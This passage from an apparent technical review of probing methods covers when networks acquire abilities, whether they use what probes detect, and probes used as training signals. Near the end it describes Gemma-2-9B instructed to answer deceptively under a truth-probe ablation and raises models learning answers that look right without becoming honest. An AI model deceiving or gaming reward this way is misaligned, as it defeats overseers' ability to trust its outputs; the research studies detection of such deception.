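Retraining the network adds further variation. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as copying, addition and multiplication, and recorded the step at which the network began to get at least half its answers right on each task. Across three seeds, this step typically varied by 300 to 3,600 for the harder tasks. In one run of the smallest network, it was 5,700 for two-digit addition, 6,500 for a medium-difficulty version of modular arithmetic (finding a remainder) and 6,900 for multiplication. These gaps are too small to establish an order from a single run.

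The amount of data matters both for fitting the probe and for testing it. Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech probes scored above 90% on an untrained network when fitted on all their training data, but well below that when fitted on 1% of it. If a score of 90% counted as having learned parts of speech, the probes with all the data would date that learning to before the first training step, and those with 1% would date it to some point during training. Reblitz-Richardson compared six moral themes with only 16 test examples each. At step 1,000 the best layer scored 100% on authority and 87.5% on care, a difference of two examples, and Reblitz-Richardson rightly draws no conclusion about which was learned first.

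### After accuracy stops moving

In the OLMo-2 study, accuracy on morally loaded words reached 0.94 at step 4,000 and then hardly changed. At the later checkpoints for which Reblitz-Richardson lists values, it ranged from 0.946 to 0.958, so noise would largely determine the step at which it crossed a threshold of 0.95. The classes can also keep moving apart without changing accuracy once every example is on the correct side of the probe's boundary.

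Fragility is a measure that can still respond to such changes. After fitting a probe to clean activations, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the test activations and looked for the level at which the probe stopped working. This critical noise is

σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy on h + ε falls below 0.6

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. The levels tried were 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. A low σ* means that the representation is fragile.

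For a linear probe, the critical noise measures how far the examples are from the decision boundary. An example at distance d from the boundary stays on the right side with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example is at the same distance, accuracy falls to 0.6 when σ is about 3.95d. Doubling the distance doubles the critical noise, even though accuracy without noise is 100% in both cases. The measure misses smaller changes because the noise levels are widely spaced. Any distance between about 0.76 and 2.53 gives a critical noise of 10.

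The critical noise, σ*, cannot show when learning began. When the probe scores below 0.6 without noise, σ* is set to the lowest value on the list regardless of the representation, so its early rise partly reflects the rise in accuracy. After accuracy levelled off, the average σ* fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. The representation therefore seems to have become more fragile for most of the observed run.

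Most of this change came from the scale of the activations. Halving every activation also halves its distance from the boundary, so half as much noise causes the same errors, even though the classes overlap no more than before. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test with each layer's activations rescaled to the same typical size at every checkpoint, and the average critical noise stayed nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0. Reblitz-Richardson recommends rescaling when comparing layers and regards the original measure as valid within a layer. But the flat curve suggests that scale also changes between checkpoints, so comparisons over training need rescaled activations too.

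A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that fragility can detect something accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson trained three versions of the model from the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on ordinary prose by Darwin. The best layer's final accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 in all three. After rescaling, the critical noise, calculated with a formula instead of the fixed noise levels, was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other texts. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the tales and the statements barely excluded zero, at 0.01 to 0.91.

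### Does a sharp rise mean that learning was sudden?

A sharp rise in accuracy can come from how researchers score answers. If a network gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p climbs from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Billa credits a 2023 study by Schaeffer and others with showing that accuracy can make gradual improvement look sudden. Billa found the same effect, with the average log probability of the right answer passing the midpoint of its rise 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy passed 50%.

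The earlier date is not necessarily better. Billa's networks chose among 41 possible characters, so guessing gives the right one a probability of 1/41, or about 0.024. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1/41 and 1 is 1/√41, or about 0.16. A network that gives each correct character a probability of 0.16 almost never gets a long answer right, and accuracy at Billa's log-probability dates was typically between 0% and 15%. Billa therefore kept the accuracy rule, which at least marks when the network can usually do the task.

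Scoring a probe by token and the network by whole answer can also exaggerate the probe's lead. Just before Billa's smallest network passed 50% on two-digit addition, a linear probe predicted 75% of the answer's tokens correctly, while the network got 43% of whole answers right. But 75% accuracy on each of three digits would make about 42% of whole answers correct, so the two figures may reflect the same ability. In copying, the gap is too large to be explained by the scoring. The probe got 81% of tokens right, which would make about 35% of five-token answers correct, but the network got no answers right.

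The spacing of checkpoints can create the appearance of a jump as well. Suppose a score improves fastest at the first step and slows down from then on, so that the remaining distance to its final value is c·exp(−t/τ), where c is the total improvement and τ sets the speed. If the checkpoints double in training time, the gain between steps t and 2t is

c·(exp(−t/τ) − exp(−2t/τ))

This is largest at t = τ ln 2, where it equals a quarter of the total improvement. On a logarithmic time axis, the curve looks flat, then steep, then flat again. So the fact that 33 of the 35 word categories in Pythia-160M made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000 does not by itself show that they were learned suddenly.

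Some rises are sharp even with a continuous score and closely spaced checkpoints. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on a task where every input is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of a few relevant inputs. Knowing only some of the relevant inputs doesn't help predict the label, so a network seems to have nothing to learn from until it has found them all. In most of their networks, loss and accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then improved rapidly.

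None of a million trials succeeded almost immediately, as a few should have if training searched at random until it happened on the answer. How long a network took also depended mainly on its initial weights, and much less on the random order of its examples. Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually during the plateau, which distinguished these runs from training on random labels.

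A simplified network that they analysed mathematically shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden result. Suppose there are 300 inputs in three groups of 100, with one relevant input in each group. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. All weights start at 1. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone, while each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The three relevant weights stay equal, so their common value w follows

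dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t)

and w grows without limit as t approaches 1. Meanwhile, the other 99 inputs in each group add noise to its sum, with a standard deviation of about 10. A probe that reads one group's sum and predicts its relevant input would improve well before the network's answers did:

| Time t | Relevant weight | Probe for one relevant input (%) | Network's accuracy (%) |
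|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 58 | 50.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 69 | 52.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 84 | 66 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 98 | 94 |

The sharp rise in this network is real, because its answers were almost worthless for most of the run and then became reliable. Barak and colleagues proved that, with three or more groups, the share of time spent near chance approaches 100% as the groups get larger. Yet the weights changed smoothly throughout, so the rise marks when the ability became usable, not when learning began. A probe for the final answer on the network's output would also have stayed near chance, so researchers have to know which ingredient to probe for to see the earlier progress.

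Researchers have found similar early signs in grokking, where a network fits its training examples long before it gets new ones right. According to Billa, Nanda and others (2023) could predict the later jump in accuracy on new examples by measuring the size of the network's weights and the periodic components it used for modular arithmetic. They derived these measures from an understanding of how the network solved the task.

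A change that comes before learning is weaker evidence. Billa found that RankMe, the estimate of how many directions the activations use, fell and recovered before the network learned each hard task. But RankMe fell within the first 1,000 steps or so for all tasks, and the hard ones took thousands of steps to learn, so this order was almost guaranteed. Among the hard tasks, how low RankMe fell did not predict which one the network would learn first.

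A more demanding test is whether several kinds of change happen together. He et al. split Pythia's readout into directions shared by groups of tokens and tracked six measures, such as how much these directions rotated and how much their strength changed. They multiplied the six together, so that a period scored highly only if every measure was high, and compared the scores with those they got after shifting each measure independently in time. In all three Pythia models, the changes coincided between about steps 512 and 1,600 (p = 0.005 in the two smaller models and 0.04 in the largest). In OLMo-2 7B, the highest-scoring period came later and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

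## Does the network use what a probe finds?

As the one-layer version of Othello-GPT suggested, a layer can hold information that nothing after it uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, and both are 1 for pictures of animals and −1 for all other pictures. A probe on either activation is right every time, but if the next layer uses only the first, changing the second has no effect on the network's output. To find out which activation the network uses, researchers have to intervene, which means changing the activations and watching the output.

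### Readable properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether networks encode a property that cannot help with their task. They trained sentence encoders, most of them LSTMs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Another version had the same number of sentence pairs but mixed the tenses. They then probed the encoders trained on each version for tense, using new sentences in both tenses. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for the object. The table gives the results for an LSTM that averages its activations over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

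| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training (%) | Probe accuracy, property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training sentences, so the probes were not just memorising words. Much of the information came from the word vectors, which the encoders had taken from an earlier model. When the encoders started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

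In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, and was more accurate on networks with more units. Training puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard information it doesn't need, so a high probe score is poor evidence that a property matters for the task.

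### Three grades of evidence

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims researchers might be making when they say a network represents a property. In the paper's example, a robot is told to pick up a red mug, and the property is the height of whatever object the instruction names.

The property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it well on new examples of the same kind. A probe could pass this test by always reporting the height of the red mug, if every instruction in its data named that mug. Strong decodability requires the same probe, without refitting, to stay accurate when the experimenters change what the property depends on, for example by asking for a blue bowl instead. The property is steerable if changing the activations along the probe's direction makes the robot act as though the property had changed.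 To change the property from c to c′, they replace the activations h with

h′ = h + ((c′ − c) / ‖w‖²) w

where w is the probe's weights. The probe's prediction then changes by exactly c′ − c, because w · w = ‖w‖². The test is whether the robot's actions also change to what they would be if the property really were c′.

| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weak decodability | A signal that goes along with the property is linearly readable on this kind of input. | Whether the signal is the property or something correlated with it |
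| Strong decodability | The probe's prediction follows the property when the inputs change in the tested way. | Whether anything later in the network reads the signal |
| Steerability | Changing the activations along this direction changes the output as expected. | Whether the network relies on this direction when nobody intervenes |

Controls such as Jin and Rinard's altered instructions can strengthen the case that activations encode a property, but they don't test whether the network uses it.

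Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the three tests to π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. A probe on the first layer of its language model predicted what fraction of the task remained, with an r² of 0.95. But when they swapped the object in the instruction, asking for an apple while the robot was moving a pear, the prediction hardly changed. The prediction probably depended on the images alone.

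They then fitted a new probe to the tenth layer, with training data that included swapped instructions labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the swaps, though its r² on ordinary examples was only 0.33. They count this as strong decodability, but the result is weaker than their definition suggests, because the probe was trained on the same kind of change that was meant to test it.

Task progress failed the steering test. Shifting the first layer's activations by the equivalent of a fifth of the task, along a direction found by a probe on that layer, did not change what probes found in later layers or make the robot act as it would have later in the task. However, the earlier probe's output at the first layer had not depended on the instruction. The experiment shows that this direction has little effect, but another direction might work.

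### Removing a property

Steering gives a property a new value. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the property instead and measured how much worse the network did at its own task. To remove what a probe with weights w reads, they replaced h with

h′ = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

Now w · h′ is 0 for every input, so the probe can no longer distinguish between inputs. A different probe may still be able to, so they fitted a new one to h′ and removed its direction too. They repeated this until a new probe was at most one percentage point more accurate than always giving the most common answer. This procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, removes one direction per class in each round when there are several classes.

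They applied it to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 activations per word, and used BERT's output layer to predict each word from what was left. The words were visible in the input, and BERT got 94% of them right before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right, random directions removed (%) | Words right, property removed (%) |
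|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not hurt the network's performance. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-start result shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the network uses the information.

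The kind of error BERT makes after the removal also suggests that it uses parts of speech. In a version of the test where BERT had to fill in masked words, Elazar and colleagues looked at 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation. BERT predicted a noun or verb in 200 of them before the removal and in 3,982 afterwards. In one sentence, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

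The procedure may remove too much. To remove dependency types, it took away 738 of the 768 directions, which would ruin the predictions whatever those directions encoded. With masked words, removing dependency types and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.67%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses dependency types, although Elazar and colleagues conclude that these types are important for predicting words.

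Removal also affects any other feature the probe gives weight to. According to *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), probes give some weight to other features even when the set-up is designed to favour learning only the intended one. To check whether removal had taken out other information, Elazar and colleagues gave the true labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. BERT regained all its lost accuracy with coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8% with dependency types, so in that case the procedure had removed more than the labels could replace.

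The procedure may also remove too little, because it deletes only what linear probes can read, and later layers can sometimes rebuild the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. The result can also depend on the layer. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer made no difference to its predictions, but removing them from some middle layers, with words masked, reduced accuracy. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

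### Readable in one place, used in another

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a probe can read at each depth of a network with what affects the output. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in a picture. The network has a token for each patch of the picture and an extra one, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. They used activation patching, copying a token's activations from a run on one picture into a run on another, and checked whether the answer moved towards the count in the first picture.

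Copying the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers, although a probe could read the count from it with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers. Copying a token for a patch containing a shape could change the answer in the middle layers, even though probes on these tokens read the count poorly there. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were more than 90% accurate, but copying them had no effect.

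The lack of effect in the final layers is partly a result of the design. The answer comes from the CLS token, so the other tokens in the last layer cannot influence it. The result for the CLS token in the middle layers is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the count there is useless. Later layers keep adding information from the rest of the picture, which may override the copied count. Huang and Chang offer a similar explanation but call it preliminary.

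The poor probe scores in the middle layers are also compatible with the effect of copying. In one test, copying a token from a picture with three shapes into a run on a picture with one raised the answer to two but never to three. The token seems to carry a rough count, which can influence the answer but is too imprecise for a probe to predict the exact number. The probes may also have overfitted, since the dataset had only 750 training pictures and each token had 768 activations.

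### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Both steering and removal use the direction of a probe's weights. That direction can be wrong even if the network uses the property and the probe predicts it well. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how this happens when researchers fit a probe to a numerical property by ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error with no penalty on the weights.

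They describe the activations along their principal directions, which are uncorrelated with one another. If the fit includes a penalty λ‖w‖², known as ridge regression, the weight on each direction is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and cov is their covariance with the property. Without the penalty, the weight is simply cov/σ². A direction that has nothing to do with the property still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the property's standard deviation. Its weight is therefore about

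σ_f / (σ√n)

which becomes larger as the activations along that direction vary less. For illustration, take 10,000 examples of a property with a standard deviation of 1, and two principal directions:

| | Direction the network uses | Unrelated, nearly constant direction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the activations | 1 | 0.001 |
| Covariance with the property | 0.9 | 0.00001 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.9 | 10 |
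| Typical effect on the prediction | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Weight with λ = 100 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

Without a penalty, the probe's weights point about 85° away from the direction that the network uses. This barely affects the probe's predictions, because the weight of 10 multiplies activations of about 0.001. But an intervention along the probe's direction mostly changes something that the network doesn't use. With the penalty, the probe's direction almost exactly matches the one that the network uses.

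Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, when they probed it for the birth years of named people. To test a direction, they took two people and replaced the first person's activation along that direction with the second person's. They then checked whether the model's predicted birth decade moved to the second person's. For comparison, they used gradient descent to search directly for the direction whose replacement had the intended effect on the output.

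| Direction | Error in predicting the year | Error after the replacement | Angle to the directly searched direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Probe with a ridge penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Found by direct search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe predicted the birth year best, but using it for the replacement gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no replacement. A test on new examples would have revealed a problem here, because the probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. In a small transformer, however, the unpenalised probe predicted new examples about ten times better than the penalised one, yet steering with it had almost no effect. That example is rather extreme, because when the probe was fitted to all the data, 91.5% of its squared weight lay on a single direction with a variance of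 about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error.

They recommend fitting probes with a range of penalties, testing each by intervention and keeping the probe whose effect on the output is closest to correct. Choosing the penalty by prediction error on the training examples would always favour no penalty. On Llama, the interventions became less accurate again when the penalty was too large. The method requires researchers to know what the output should be after the intervention. The penalty removes one cause of misleading directions but doesn't guarantee that the probe finds the direction the network uses. The derivation applies to numerical properties, whereas most probes predict classes. Task progress is a numerical property, so the failed attempt to steer the robot might have a similar cause.

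The weights can also mislead when the probe's overall direction does affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters told Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 language model, to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true. They took a probe that detects whether a statement is true and removed its direction from the activations, which changed 18% of the model's answers. So, despite the paper's title, the direction had a causal effect.

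They then asked which parts of the direction were responsible. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, split the activations into 16,384 features. The experimenters removed 16 at a time:

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Most closely aligned with the probe's weights | 6.1 |
| Closely aligned, and with a large estimated influence on the answer | 12.1 |
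| Chosen by both alignment and how active they were | 17.6 |
| Random | 0.8 |

The random features are a weak control, because most features are zero for any one input and removing them changes little. The other rows are more informative. A feature can be closely aligned with the probe and still matter little if it is rarely active, just as a large weight on a nearly constant direction adds little to a prediction. So a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the network uses unless one also considers how much the activations vary.

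The removals did not make the model answer honestly. Across 800 statements, removing the features in the second row changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features had pushed the model towards "True", whether or not that was correct. Tiwari and colleagues tested mainly one model at one layer, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

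### Probes and outputs during training

Researchers can compare a probe with the network's output at every checkpoint to see whether they improve together. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* does this for Pythia-1.4B. As in its reinforcement-learning experiment, the model had to recall one name's task from the prompt, which here listed six tasks. The model was tested on 400 trials at each checkpoint, and the table covers only those it answered incorrectly. The table divides these errors by whether the probe's top candidate was correct and whether the model gave the correct task a probability of at least one in six, the chance level.

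| Training step | Wrong answers | Probe right, model's probability low | Probe right, model's probability at least 1/6 | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 64 | 11 | 255 |
| 8,000 | 321 | 64 | 10 | 247 |
| 32,000 | 306 | 134 | 22 | 150 |
| 143,000 | 272 | 147 | 78 | 47 |

The model made fewer errors overall, but the number of errors where the probe was right grew. Those where the model gave the correct task a low probability rose from 64 to 147, while those where the probability was not low rose faster, from 11 to 78. The low-probability share of these errors therefore fell from 85% to 65%, so the model's output was also moving towards the correct answer. The rise from 64 to 147 does not by itself show that the model increasingly had the answer and failed to use it.

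According to the paper, the table shouldn't be read as a record of individual trials. The experimenters chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, and the saved data don't identify the prompts, so nobody can tell whether the same trials moved from one group to another. A low probability also doesn't mean that the information failed to reach the output. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, each of which is correct half the time. It always gives the first answer a score of 0, and it gives the second a score of −1 when the second is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses the first answer, so it is wrong half the time, but the second answer's score still shows which answer is correct.

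To test whether the output scores had lost information, the experimenters trained one classifier on the model's final activations and another on its scores for the 25 possible tasks. On 193 prompts that the last checkpoint answered incorrectly, the first classifier was right 14% of the time and the second 18%, so the test detected no advantage for the activations. This result doesn't support the idea that the model lost the answer between its last layer and its output, but the test is weak because each classifier had only 20 training examples per task and the test prompts had a different format.

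The experimenters also tried to repair the errors by steering. They pushed the activations from the model's wrong answer towards a target, which was either the correct task or whatever the probe predicted:

| Training step | Errors | Repaired, correct task as target | Repaired, probe's prediction as target | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
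| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

By step 8,000, steering towards the correct task already repaired 80% of the errors, so the model's output responded to these directions long before the end of training. Repairs from steering towards the probe's target increased later, possibly because the probe chose the correct task more often, but the saved totals aren't enough to confirm this. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, repairs from both kinds of steering increased substantially after step 8,000. Successful repairs don't show that the model uses these directions when nobody intervenes.

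A separate analysis probed the same layer at every checkpoint. Probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. By the end of training, the task was therefore more readable from that layer than the model's answers indicated, but there was no detectable difference in when the two accuracies began to rise.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a much larger gap early in training. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations for one of them, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked the model which sentence had been altered and fitted a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations at the end of the prompt.

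| Checkpoint | Probe accuracy (%) | Model's own accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

The probe was already 37.2% accurate before the first training step, compared with 11.1% for guessing, so even random weights carried a trace of the altered sentence to the end of the prompt. In a separate test with random networks and no question, part of the trace remained after another 256 tokens of text. The model may have learned to report a trace that was easy to read, which weakens the case that a correct answer requires any general ability to inspect its own computation.

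The gap at the early checkpoint may have causes other than a failure to use the information. The probe had 288 labelled examples, while the model had to interpret the question without any. At that stage, the model may be unable to answer many kinds of question about a list. The gap also depends heavily on the set-up. In the released model, accuracy was 89.6% when Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 0, but 37.7% when they added it at layer 6. They had chosen layer 0 after seeing which settings gave the best answers in that model.

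### Planning in a Sokoban agent

Results from probing and intervention sometimes agree. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was model-free, meaning its designers had not given it a separate component for predicting the results of its moves. The researchers investigated whether it had learned to plan anyway.

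Bush and colleagues probed for two properties of each square on the 8 × 8 board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. For both, "never" was also a possible answer. The labels came from what the network did in the rest of the game. Each probe read only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer, so it had just 160 weights for the five possible answers. Because "never" was correct for most squares, they scored the probes separately on each answer and averaged the scores.

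Probes that read the network did far better than probes that read the board itself. Reading the neighbouring positions as well helped the board probes considerably but made little difference to the network probes, so the network had already gathered the relevant information at each square. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some games, the network abandoned a route that would not work and formed a longer one.

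All of this could be true even if the network never followed the plan. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the activations that encoded the plan, and found that they could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different one. The plans also emerged during training when the network began to benefit from extra computation before a move, as one would expect if it used that computation to plan.

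The timing alone would be weak evidence, because many abilities improve together during training. It is more convincing here because the interventions show that the plans influence what the network does. To find out when this influence begins, researchers would need to repeat the interventions at successive checkpoints, as in the steering experiments on Pythia.

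## What happens when a probe is allowed to influence training?

The stop-gradient keeps a probe's errors from changing the network. Without it, the network trains on a combined loss:

L_main(ω) + λ L_probe(ω, ξ)

Here ω stands for the network's weights, ξ for the probe's, and λ sets how much the probe's loss counts. For a linear probe with a softmax, the gradient that reaches the activations is

λ Wᵀ(p − y)

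where p lists the probabilities the probe gives to the possible answers, and y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Each training step therefore tends to shift the activations towards the probe's weights for the right answer and away from its weights for the others.

Letting a probe influence training changes what a rising score means. In ResNet-50, the classes became easier to read from the middle layers even though training directly optimised only the last layer. If each middle layer had its own probe loss, the same rise would show only that training had achieved its aim. If a property neither helps nor hurts the main task, even a small weight λ on the probe loss can make it readable, because the main loss doesn't oppose the change.

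### Auxiliary heads and deep supervision

Researchers used intermediate classifiers to train networks before linear probes had their standard form. In *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) added two small classifiers partway up GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image network. Both predicted the same 1,000 classes as the main output. The team gave their losses a weight of 0.3 and discarded the classifiers after training. They worried that gradients from the output would not get back through so many layers, and expected the extra classifiers to strengthen those gradients, make the middle layers better at separating classes, and reduce overfitting.

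Lee, Xie and colleagues (2014), in *Deeply-Supervised Nets*, put a classifier on every hidden layer. They reasoned that a classifier does better on better features, so its performance can stand in for the quality of the layer. Probing rests on the same reasoning, but here the measurement became a target. For each hidden layer m, they added this term to the loss:

αₘ [‖wₘ‖² + ℓₘ − γ]₊

where wₘ are the classifier's weights, ℓₘ is its loss, αₘ sets the term's importance, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Once ‖wₘ‖² + ℓₘ falls to γ, the term vanishes and that classifier stops influencing the network.

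On MNIST, the extra classifiers lowered the test error from 0.50% to 0.39% with one type of classifier and from 0.56% to 0.51% with another, which is 11 and 5 fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. The gain was larger with few training examples. Networks with and without the extra classifiers both reached almost zero training error, so the extra classifiers helped by improving generalisation to new digits.

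*Going Deeper with Convolutions* added auxiliary heads to GoogLeNet in the hope of improving gradients, but *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) found no sign that they sped up early learning. Training looked almost identical with and without the auxiliary head until both networks were accurate, and then the network with the head pulled slightly ahead. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two heads did no harm. The paper concludes that the heads act as regularisers.

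Extra classifiers can also reduce accuracy. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that simple classifiers on hidden layers may do this in very deep networks by pushing early layers towards features that serve a short-term objective. One response is to use fewer classifiers. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) uses the size of the gradients to decide where to place them. Another is to give the extra classifiers different labels from the main output, as *Deep Supervision with Intermediate Concepts* (2018) does with a hierarchy of related concepts.

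### Neural stethoscopes

Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Stethoscopes*, combined measuring and training in one framework. A stethoscope is a side branch with one hidden layer that predicts a chosen property from the network's activations. The branch always trains to predict the property as well as it can, and λ determines what its gradient does to the network:

| λ | Mode | Effect on the network |
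|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analytic | None, as with an ordinary tracking probe |
| Positive | Auxiliary | Makes the property easier to read |
| Negative | Adversarial | Makes the property harder to read |

The adversarial mode needs a small change to work well. Suppose the property has two possible values and the branch gives the true one a probability p. Its loss is −log p, whose gradient with respect to the branch's output score has size 1 − p. When the branch is confident and right, 1 − p is close to zero, so the network gets almost no signal just when it has the most to change. Fuchs and colleagues instead train the network to lower the branch's loss on flipped labels, −log(1 − p). The gradient of that loss has size p, which is close to 1 in the same case.

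*Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes* (Fuchs, Groth and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a network that predicts from a picture whether a block tower will fall. A tower is globally stable, meaning it stands, if the centre of mass of everything above each joint lies over the area of contact. It is locally stable if the same holds when only the block directly above each joint is counted. Local stability is easy to see but does not determine whether the tower will stand, since blocks higher up can counterbalance an overhanging one.

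The dataset had 4,000 simulated towers, each pictured from 16 angles. In the easy half, local and global stability always agreed, and in the hard half they always disagreed. The table gives the network's accuracy at predicting global stability:

| Type of tower | Trained on all (%) | Trained on easy (%) | Trained on hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: stands, locally stable | 99 | 98 | 35 |
| Easy: falls, locally unstable | 97 | 97 | 66 |
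| Hard: stands, locally unstable | 94 | 68 | 34 |
| Hard: falls, locally stable | 94 | 65 | 67 |

After training on easy towers, the network classified only two-thirds of the hard ones correctly, so it had partly relied on local stability. After training on hard towers, its accuracy averaged 51%. It predicted a fall for about two-thirds of the towers of every type, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

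In analytic mode, stethoscopes at several depths showed that local stability was most readable shortly before the end of the network, while global stability kept getting more readable. Fuchs and colleagues took this as a hint that local stability was a distraction from the main task, and then tested that idea by changing the training.

Adding an auxiliary stethoscope that predicted at which joint a tower would fail raised the accuracy of the network trained on hard towers from 51% to 90%. This worked when λ, the weight on the auxiliary loss, was between 0.5 and 16. Smaller values had too little effect, and larger ones made the auxiliary task dominate the main one. The joint labels are more detailed than the standing-or-falling labels, and the branch read the last layer before the output, so the gain may come more from the better labels than from the branch.

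Using an adversarial stethoscope to suppress local stability in the network trained on easy towers raised its accuracy on hard towers from 66% to 88%. The stethoscope had trained on pictures of hard towers, which the main task had not, but the extra pictures alone do not seem to explain the gain, because accuracy on hard towers fell when the same pictures and labels were used in auxiliary mode. As λ approached −10, the benefit disappeared and the network's predictions became more closely tied to local stability again. The stethoscope was then doing worse than guessing, which is possible only if the activations still carry information about local stability.

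The stethoscope's low score therefore can't show that the network has discarded information about local stability. The convincing evidence is the network's accuracy on hard towers, which the stethoscope did not measure.

### Should developers train models on probe scores?

The same idea has become controversial in AI safety. Most methods for making a language model harmless or honest reward answers that look right. A model might learn to produce such answers without becoming more honest, and a probe on its activations might detect dishonesty that the answers don't show. Wehner and Fritz (2025) use lying as the motivating example in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* because it is hard to detect from text alone.

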